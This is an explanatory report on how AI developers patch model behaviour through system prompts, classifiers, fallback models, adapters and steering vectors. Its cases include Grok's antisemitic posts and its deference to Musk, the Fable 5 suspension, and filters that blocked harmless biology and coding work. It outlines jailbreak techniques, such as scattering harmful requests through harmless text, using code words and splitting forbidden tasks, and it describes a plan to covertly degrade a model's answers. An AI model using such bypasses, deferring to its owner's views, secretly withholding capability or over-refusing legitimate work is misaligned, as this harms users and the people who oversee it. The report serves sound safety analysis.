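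*Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from deeplearning.ai, describes how Grok began inserting false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans into replies on unrelated subjects in May 2025. The next day, the chatbot appeared to work normally. xAI said an employee had bypassed its code review to modify Grok, but it did not name the employee or disclose the change. Grok attributed its behavior to an instruction in its system prompt to accept "white genocide" as real, but a chatbot can easily make up such an explanation.

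The overnight recovery does not show where the change was, since OpenAI restored an old GPT-4o checkpoint in only about a day. xAI's remedies are better evidence, because it promised measures to stop employees changing the system prompt without authorisation and said it would publish the prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also blamed the same change when Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. That July, a congressional task force dated the change to 14 May and asked what checks xAI had introduced since (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

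By then Grok had failed again. According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code that feeds into the chatbot brought back old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline.

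xAI looked for the lines responsible by running ablations, which means removing one part of a system at a time and observing the effect. It blamed three lines: a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and an instruction to write engaging, humanlike replies. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. The company removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

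xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. That is plausible as an explanation of why Grok changed overnight. It says less about why three fairly mild instructions were enough. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a tweak to the system prompt cannot push other companies' models into Nazism. On his view, xAI's looser approach to safety had left the model easy to tip over, which would be a fault in θ. A stolen copy of the weights would come without the three lines, but would be just as susceptible if someone supplied them.

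Outsiders had little chance of finding the cause, because the line about political correctness that xAI later blamed had never appeared in the prompts the company had published since May. Willison first suspected two other lines, which were in those prompts. xAI was updating the public collection by hand, and Willison urged it to publish every new prompt automatically.

Grok 4, released that same week, had a different fault. When asked for its opinion on a divisive subject, it often looked up Musk's. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed this with a question about colonising Mars. When users asked which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts about it. Its official system prompt contained no instruction to do this. Willison's explanation was that the model had information that xAI had built it and that Musk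 owned xAI, and inferred that his views should guide its own. Grok 4 gave a fuller answer with more varied sources when someone asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support.

xAI responded in the prompt, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports. By 13 July it had added a comment to Grok's system prompt saying that relying on its developers' public statements was not the policy it wanted for a "truth-seeking AI". The comment went on: "a fix to the underlying model is in the works." Two days later xAI announced an instruction for Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

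xAI added another instruction after users asked Grok 4 for its surname. Grok 4 has none, so it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme from the week before. The instruction, quoted in Willison (2025), told Grok not to rely on outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later had to extend it to cover users who explicitly asked for a search.

It is unclear whether xAI ever made the promised fix to the model. The reports that mention it are from July 2025, and none of them shows that the company made it. xAI may have trained the habit out of a later Grok without describing the change that way. Either way, a copy of the original Grok 4 weights would still tend to side with Musk, though it could not look up his latest posts without access to X.

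### Do hot-fixes move into training?

Breunig theorizes that developers work in a cycle. They notice a fault, suppress it with a line in the system prompt, train the next model not to have it, and then delete the line. OpenAI's account of the goblins describes the prompt line and the training change, but not yet the deletion. For Claude, the evidence comes mostly from people who compare its published prompts.

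Breunig found that none of the hot-fixes in the Claude 3.7 prompt remained in the Claude 4 prompt. One had told the model to count letters step by step, a task language models were notoriously bad at. When he asked Claude 4 how many Rs there are in "strawberry", it answered correctly. He considers it almost certain that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to correct these faults. His test shows that Claude 4 could answer that question without the instruction, but not that Anthropic trained for it, because a generally better model might learn to count letters anyway.

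The Claude 4 prompt also had a new instruction not to open an answer by praising the question. Breunig links it to the uproar over GPT-4o's flattery about a month earlier, which he thinks came too late for Anthropic to address in training. Anthropic has not confirmed the link.

Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (April 2026) reported that two style rules had disappeared. One discouraged actions written between asterisks, such as a shrug or wave. The other told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison wrote that Anthropic had dropped them "presumably because the new model no longer misbehaves in the same way". The asterisk rule fits that explanation well, because it is still absent from the style section of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the system prompt page for a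 later model.

The rule about "honestly" has a more awkward history.

| System prompt | Rule against "honestly" |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Present |
| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Absent |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Absent |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Present, with a reason added |
| Opus 5, as revised in November 2026 | Present, with a reason added |

The added reason is that such words make Claude sound disingenuous. Breunig, writing about Fable 5.1, guessed that the habit had been hard to train out or that someone had reported it too late. Given the longer record, it is also possible that training removed the habit in Opus 4.7 and brought it back in a later model, or that Anthropic removed the rule too early. In either case, a rule's absence from one prompt is weak evidence that the fault has been permanently fixed.

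Anthropic also deletes instructions without having trained away a particular fault, because newer models follow instructions better and the old text has become unnecessary or even harmful. It cut 80% of the system prompt for Claude Code, its coding agent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*. Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said that Fable 5 generation models "want a smaller system prompt" and that examples tend to constrain them. Breunig noticed a similar change in Fable 5.1's chat prompt, where Anthropic had replaced numerical guidance on how many searches to run with a request to use as many as needed. He suspects the model had followed the old numbers too literally.

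An instruction may also have moved to a part of the prompt that outsiders cannot see. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that Fable 5.1's published prompt no longer had rules for ending abusive conversations. When he asked the model, its reply described such rules in detail and attributed them to a separate block of text for the tool that ends conversations. A model's account of its own prompt isn't fully reliable, but some prompt text is certainly unpublished. Anthropic says it publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use other versions.

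Some instructions stay in the system prompt even though Anthropic has had time to train them into the model. The November 2026 prompts for Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 all state that the helpline of NEDA, an American eating disorder charity, is permanently disconnected, and name another to use instead. The warning adds little text, and a wrong number could do real harm. Anthropic added a rule to Fable 5.1's prompt against telling people that self-harm works or helps. Breunig is sure that the company also trains for this, and sees the rule as an extra nudge. If he is right, the same correction can be in both the prompt and the weights, and a stolen copy of the weights would keep whatever part of it came from training.

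Anthropic has confirmed that it used prompt updates to deal with weaknesses in Fable 5 and that it shortened the Claude Code prompt for its newer models. It has not publicly confirmed that it used training to fix the fault behind any of the deleted lines above. The cycle Breunig describes probably happens at Anthropic, but we can't tell how often from the prompts alone. A fairer check would be a version of the sorting test that runs Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 over the API and counts how often each writes "honestly".

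### One model name, many prompts

Developers can add a new instruction to the prompts of older models as well as train the fix into the next one. In April 2026 Willison listed several additions to Opus 4.7's prompt. They told Claude to attempt a task before asking about minor details, and allowed it to decline to give a one-word answer to a contested question. The November revision in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) gives the older model the same guidance.

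Anthropic has changed the system prompt for Haiku 4.5, a small and fast Claude model, at least twice under the same model name. Under Anthropic's rule, the model's full ID, claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, refers to a single fixed set of weights. The first published prompt dates from 15 October 2025. Willison (2025) recorded that on 19 November Anthropic added a passage from the new Opus 4.5 prompt saying that Claude need not apologise to someone who is insulting it. Anthropic's Russian-language page, *Системные подсказки Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026), marks the changes in the next version, dated 18 January 2026, including an updated list of the Claude 4.5 models. When Willison described the prompt page in September, he mentioned the October and January versions but not the November change, so the dated versions may not record every revision.

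Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) adds a version dated 9 November 2026, more than a year after the date in the model's ID. That version includes a real counterpart to the invented children's cough medicine case. If a user asks about medicine for a child, Haiku 4.5 may take the dose only from the product's label, which it must find through web search or get from the user. Without the label, it must not state any amount, even from memory or by calculating from the child's weight, and should refer the user to a pharmacist or doctor.

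Anthropic does not say whether Haiku 4.5 had been giving wrong doses. The rules for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 are looser in places. For example, they exempt healthcare professionals who ask as part of their work, which suggests that Anthropic adjusts the text to each model. When Haiku 4.5 runs without this prompt, the restriction does not apply, and the model may answer from memory.

Not every prompt revision corrects a fault, so counting every dated prompt as a fix would overstate the number of fixes. Fable 5.1's prompt gained long rules against reproducing song lyrics and drawing copyrighted characters within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Willison doubts the timing was a coincidence. If he is right, the company was responding more to a legal risk than to a change in how the model behaved.

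### Facts that arrive after training

Developers also use the system prompt to supply facts that are too recent to be in a model's training data. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives January 2025 as the reliable knowledge cutoff, the date after which the model cannot reliably answer questions about events. The product adds today's date to the system prompt at the start of a conversation so that Claude can tell how old its knowledge is.

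One notice concerns Anthropic itself. The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. By August, Willison had found a summary of these events in Opus 5's prompt, and by November the same notice was in Haiku 4.5's prompt. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to confirm the suspension if asked, and says that the model "knows about them only from this notice". Without the notice, Claude might deny the suspension if a user mentioned it.

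Anthropic can update such facts with very little delay. On 30 October 2026, the Opus 4.6 prompt listed Fable 5.1 among the newest models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record the launch of Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the Opus 4.6 prompt of that date already named it.

The Opus 4.6 system prompt includes a notice about the 2024 US presidential election that corrects a fault in what the model learned. It states that Donald Trump won and took office on 20 January 2025. The weights should already contain this fact, since the model's reliable cutoff is the end of May 2025. But according to Willison, without the notice the model would deny that Trump was president, partly because it had learned that he falsely claimed to have won in 2020. Another likely reason is that training data contains relatively little about the last few months before a cutoff, so a model learns them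 weakly.

Anthropic dropped the line about the president from the prompt for Opus 4.7, whose reliable cutoff is January 2026, and Willison attributes the change to the newer training data. This is perhaps the simplest example of a prompt fix moving into the weights, because later training data would contain the fact whether or not anyone tried to fix the error. A stolen copy of Opus 4.6, run without its prompt, could still name the wrong president.

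Some notices describe the product around the model. For example, Opus 5's prompt includes a notice that a user who chose Fable may be talking to Opus 5 because a safeguard redirected the request. Opus 5 could not get this information from its weights.

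## Classifiers and fallback models: fixes that block or redirect requests

The safeguard that redirects those requests is a classifier with its own weights. A developer can retrain it, or adjust the score at which it triggers, without changing the main model's weights, so these fixes lie in F. They take longer than adding a line to a system prompt, because the developer has to produce training data and test the result. A stricter classifier also tends to block more of the harmless requests.

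### From written rules to a working filter

Anthropic has described its method in two papers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a constitution, a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and restrict. (Anthropic uses the same word for a different document, which describes Claude's values.) The rules on chemical weapons allow topics such as common medicines and high-school chemistry, and restrict topics such as acquiring or purifying controlled chemicals.

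The researchers then used a helpful-only model to write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. They added harmless text from contractors to show the classifier what ordinary use looks like. Finally, they fine-tuned Claude models on the labelled examples. To update the classifier, a developer can change a rule, generate new examples from it and train again.

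A classifier that checks answers has to work while the user is reading. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to estimate, at every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. They tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives, which are harmless requests flagged by mistake. Under one limit, the false positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the unguarded system's.

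Their first prototype lacked tight limits of this kind. It withstood an estimated 4,720 hours of attacks by about 183 active testers, who were looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question in a field. No jailbreak they reported got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, which would make it useless as a product.

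One report looked like a complete success until the researchers found a bug in the code around the classifier. The bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. A developer can fix a bug like this without training anything.

For the next version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of allowed topics, reset the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. In automated tests, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Refusals on claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computation.

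Sharma and colleagues also compared classifiers with refusal training, which changes θ. On a sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and about 14% against one trained to refuse. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and input and output classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. The testers had written these prompts to get past a guarded system, often by rewording the question until it looked harmless, so the small effect of refusal training here is weak evidence of how it handles plain requests.

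### A cheaper filter that reads the main model's activations

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split up a harmful request and scatter the pieces through harmless text, or get the model to answer in code words that looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. Both methods made the model less capable. Under two such attacks, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. The losses varied enough to suggest that attackers could find methods that reduce capability less.

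In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. It roughly halved the rate of serious breaks but needed 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce the computation, they had a lightweight classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to the heavier classifier. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because a flag there leads to a second check, not a refusal.

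In the final design, the cheap stage is a linear probe:

`p = σ(W·a + b)`

Here, a is the main model's activations at one token, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed a, so the probe adds very little work. The researchers estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. During training, they averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not get a whole answer flagged.

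If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

`z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier`

Each z is a score before conversion to a probability. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The researchers compared four designs. "Serious breaks" are attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

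| Design | Added computation, first generation = 100 | Serious breaks per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for the comparison | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. The evidence on security is weaker. The last three rows are based on two, five and one serious breaks respectively, too few to show that the final design is safer than the two above it. The final design also refused slightly more traffic than those two. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, but that compares the final design's 0.05% rate with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. Compared with the rebuilt first generation in the table, the drop is about 32%.

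The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where the filter scored requests without acting on them. Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of attacks on the final design. Participants in the bounty programme for the two-classifier design had also found none, but experts outside the programme then found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

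### What a wider safety margin costs

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. To see why the margin can annoy so many people, suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and the classifier scores each one from 0 to 1. The developer chooses the threshold above which the service blocks a request.

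| Classifier and threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.9 | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| Original, 0.5 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Original, 0.2 | 990 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Retrained, 0.5 | 950 | 1,998 | 32% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the original classifier flags only 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, but these still make up most of what it blocks. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches 40 more harmful requests and blocks another 39,960 harmless ones, or 999 for each additional harmful request caught. Whether the lower threshold is justified depends on what the 40 requests could lead to. It might be sensible if they seek help with a biological weapon, but it would be absurd if they seek a recipe the user could find in a library.

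Retraining can make the classifier better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, which a new threshold can't do. The retrained classifier in the last row therefore catches the same 950 harmful requests with 80% fewer false positives.

A developer can also reduce the number of blocks by rewriting the rules. If questions about viruses were restricted and are now allowed, blocks will fall even if the classifier is no more accurate. A company that announces fewer blocks may have changed the threshold, the classifier, the rules, or all three.

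A fallback model makes false positives less disruptive to users. A biology student whose harmless question triggers the filter gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal, so the developer can set the filter to flag more borderline requests without driving away as many users.

### The suspension and repair of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important software. According to their system card, both have the same underlying weights. Fable 5 had extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). It also had limits on requests about developing frontier AI. Anthropic said at launch that requests fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions.

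The classifiers were one of several safeguards. Anthropic had also trained the main model to decline dangerous requests, and it analysed patterns of misuse afterwards. Anthropic later tested Mythos 5 without a system prompt or its production safeguards, and the model responded harmlessly to about 97% of harmful requests in 16 policy areas.

The same weights could also be used to do a great deal of damage. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 wrote working exploits in 221 of 250 trials against known flaws in an old version of Firefox. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's cyber evaluations when its classifiers were set to block. That difference comes from the classifiers, and a copy of the weights would not include them.

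Outsiders had tested these filters before the launch. Anthropic reports that a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards one in a brief initial session.

Researchers at Amazon found a narrower bypass, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. This first response changed A, the access rule, and stopped every use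 of the models, including the one in the report.

Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. It said the technique bypassed the filter only within its safety margin, where it blocks routine defensive work as a precaution. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it was right to compare against weaker models, because a bypass matters less if it gives an attacker nothing new.

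Anthropic nevertheless trained a new version of the cybersecurity classifier, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the rest, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The second claim matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The 99% figure also covers only one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles new ones.

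Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic found that it could identify the same vulnerabilities. For the technique that caused the suspension, the fallback may therefore have changed little except which model answered. Opus 4.8 is much weaker at cyberattacks in general, though, so the fallback still limits what someone could gain from a more ambitious request.

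Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the US Department of Commerce's centre for testing AI, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributes both this verdict and the 99% figure to Anthropic, so it does not independently confirm either.

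On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Mythos 5 had fewer filters but could return sooner because so few people could use it, which shows how far a strict access rule can substitute for a strict classifier.

The only repair Anthropic describes is the retrained classifier. Infosecurity Magazine called the result a "new version of Fable 5", which could suggest new weights, but new weights under the same model ID would have broken Anthropic's versioning rule.

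Some users nonetheless felt that the model itself had got worse. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from deeplearning.ai (whose founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board), reports that users complained within days about restricted coding and blocked questions on basic biology. The coding complaints fit Anthropic's account, because a programmer whose request triggers the new filter gets an answer from Opus 4.8 and can easily mistake this for a decline in Fable 5.

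The biology complaints are harder to connect to the June repair, which concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic had blocked nearly all biology from the start, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi's review of the launch system card, had already called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. So many of the July complaints may have been about the original filter.

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. For the most severe cases, the company promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirmed the severity. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added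 capability. Anthropic seems to have fixed the vulnerability in under three weeks mainly because the government had closed the product.

### Loosening the biology filter

In June Anthropic tightened a filter that had let something through, and in August it loosened one that had blocked too much. The two fixes corrected faults in different places. Tightening a filter stops users from reaching an unwanted ability that the main model still has. Loosening one corrects a fault in the filter itself, which had kept the main model's answer from users. A student who asked Fable 5 about cell division in June would have got a good explanation from the same weights if the classifier had let the question pass.

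Anthropic had expected false positives in biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmless and harmful biology work can also look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen it protects against.

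Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve either a beneficial or a harmful purpose. Anthropic announced the update on 7 August.

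In the company's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help with coursework, and clinicians could get more help with their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, which left the model unsuitable for professional biology research.

The 85% figure measures how often the filter triggers, not its accuracy. If the old version triggered 100 times on a sample of traffic and the new one triggers 15 times on the same sample, the new version lets through at least 85 of the requests that the old one flagged. Most of those were probably harmless, given how broad the first filter was. But Anthropic doesn't say how many harmful requests the old classifier caught and the new one misses. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the update resembles the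 retrained row in the invented example or simply a higher threshold. The rewritten constitution probably caused much of the drop, since it changed which requests the classifier was supposed to block.

By August, flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Replacing the fallback model is a separate fix that changes neither Fable 5's weights nor the classifier's. It can improve the answers to flagged requests even if the classifier flags as many as before. But a more capable fallback may also give more help to people whose requests were rightly flagged.

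### Fewer false positives in Fable 5.1

Anthropic took longer to loosen the cybersecurity filter. When it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it said Claude Code users would see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives (MacRumors, 2026). ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* also attributes the figure to Anthropic.

The size of this reduction depends on the baseline. In the system card, Anthropic compares the new safeguards with those Fable 5 had at launch, before the June repair increased false positives. Comparing them with the stricter July filter would show a larger reduction. Fable 5.1's filter still triggers more often than Opus 5's.

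This change is also less purely a classifier fix than the two earlier ones. Fable 5.1 has new weights, and its filter begins with a probe that reads the model's activations, so Anthropic presumably had to train a new probe anyway. Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of prohibited exchanges and on attacks generated by automated testers, with more emphasis on long tasks in which the model uses tools. It also set a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks.

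A classifier can have a wider margin and still produce fewer false positives if it has become better at telling defensive work from attacks. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5, and its classifiers still caught essentially all the examples of harmful cyber use.

Anthropic also changed the rules so that anyone can use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. The filter still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software is distributed. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their own source code and attackers often don't. In June, the company had retrained a classifier after Fable 5 identified vulnerabilities for Amazon's researchers. Less than three months later, it allowed at least some work of that kind for everyone. Anthropic didn't specify in its account of the June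 bypass whether the researchers supplied source code, so the work it now allows may only partly overlap with theirs.

Three outside organisations tested the new safeguards, two of them under contract, and Anthropic published summaries of their results. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours of testing but did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and could not produce anything usable as a weapon. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attackers, tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

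Trajectory Labs exposed a limit of this kind of filter. In ten sessions, its testers divided a forbidden task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 answered them without being told the overall aim. Six sessions failed. The other four produced a working exploit after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, and its policy allows each request individually. Retraining the classifier to block those requests would also block much legitimate work, so a better fix might have to look for patterns across many conversations. Since June, Anthropic has kept all traffic to Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives.

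## Adapters, steering vectors and added context: fixes that are hard to classify

A classifier can block an answer or pass the request to another model. A developer can also let the main model answer but change how it computes the answer, by attaching extra weights, altering its activations or adding text to its context. These changes are hard to classify because the developer can sometimes either build them into the checkpoint or store them separately.

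### Adapters

A language model's weights consist mostly of matrices, which are grids of numbers. The model works by multiplying its activations by one matrix after another. Full retraining can change every number in every matrix, whereas parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains far fewer. In its best-known form, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the developer leaves a matrix W alone and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product adjusts it:

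`W' = W + BA`

These are the customary letters, so A here is a matrix and not the access rule.

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. Their product is the same size as W, but each of its rows is a mixture of the same 16 rows in A, which limits how it can change the model. An adapter may still be enough to change a model's tone or make it refuse a particular kind of request.

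The developer can merge the adapter by adding BA to W once and saving the result as a new checkpoint, or keep B and A in a separate file and add their effect while the model runs. The output is the same either way. For example, let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), let B be the column (0, 1), and let A be the row (1, 1). For the input (1, 3), W gives (2, 3) and the adapter adds (0, 4), for a total of (2, 7). The merged matrix has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2), and also gives (2, 7).

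Users can't tell the two arrangements apart, but the sorting test gives a different result for each. A copy of the merged checkpoint includes the fix. If the developer attaches the adapter only when a request needs it, a copy of the main checkpoint holds the original W and behaves as the model did before the fix. An adapter file is small and may be stored near the checkpoint, so in practice a thief might well take both.

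### Steering vectors and probes

A steering vector changes the model's activations and leaves its matrices alone:

`h' = h + αv`

In this formula, h is the list of activations at one point in the model (not the harness), v is a direction in which to push them, and α sets how hard to push. A common way to find v is to run the model on two sets of texts, one with a certain trait and one without, and subtract the average activations of the second set from those of the first.

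For example, if a model had only two activations, they might average (3, 1) on formal writing and (1, 1) on casual writing, so v would be (2, 0). If α is −0.5, steering changes the activations (2.5, 4) to (1.5, 4), which should make the next words more casual. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, and steering along a direction that tracks one trait often affects others. When Anthropic steered Mythos 5 against awareness of being graded, the model also communicated differently in coding tasks.

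A steering vector for a model with 4,096 activations per layer needs only 4,096 numbers. The developer would normally store it with the software that runs the model, so a copy of the checkpoint would not include it. But some layers already add a fixed list of numbers, called a bias, to their output. If the developer adds the scaled vector αv to that bias and saves the checkpoint, every later copy will apply the steering to every request. This doesn't work if the developer wants to steer only flagged requests, because something outside the checkpoint has to decide when to apply the vector.

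A probe, such as the linear one in Anthropic's filters for Claude, reads the model's activations without changing them, so it doesn't alter what the model writes by itself. It affects the user only if another part of the system acts on its score, perhaps by stopping the answer or attaching an adapter.

A probe that reads the same 4,096 activations needs 4,097 learned numbers, one for each activation and a constant added at the end. The developer keeps these numbers with its monitoring system, so a thief would get a model that still produces the activations the probe reads, but not the probe or the code that acts on its score.

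### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development

At launch, Claude Fable 5 had limits on frontier AI development work, such as building pre-training pipelines, setting up the infrastructure to train a model across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic soon rewrote the relevant passage of the system card, but Willison (2026) preserved the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. In that version, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective on these requests through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", rather than fall back to a different model, and users would not see the change. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

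Anthropic did not say which of these methods it used. Suppose someone asked Fable 5 to repair a program that splits training across a thousand processors. Prompt modification might add a hidden instruction to give only general advice. A steering vector might push the activations away from a pattern associated with expert answers, and an adapter might make the model write weaker code. In each case, the user would get a worse answer than Fable 5 could have given and would not be told about the change.

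Some accounts, including the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026), describe the first version as a hidden switch to a weaker model. The original system card rules that out. The difference affects how the fix is classified, because a switch would have left Fable 5's own computation unchanged, whereas Anthropic had planned to alter the model's input or how the model processed it.

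The changes were probably not in the stored weights, so a stolen checkpoint would have come without the limits. Anthropic later described the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", meaning it altered the model as it ran. An adapter used this way would have been attached on request rather than merged into the weights.

Weakening a model in one subject was also difficult. According to Anthropic, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which led to apparent distress in the model. Staff tracked this through outward signs and through probes trained to detect distress in the activations. They found no more apparent distress in the launched version than in the model without the safeguard. The probes can detect a pattern associated with distress, but they can't establish whether the model feels anything.

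### The objections and the change to visible fallback

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without his knowledge is "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade these requests openly, as it did in biology and cybersecurity. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a worry that the limits would prevent academics from benchmarking the model. If Fable 5 scored badly on a test of AI engineering, the tester could not know whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had suppressed it.

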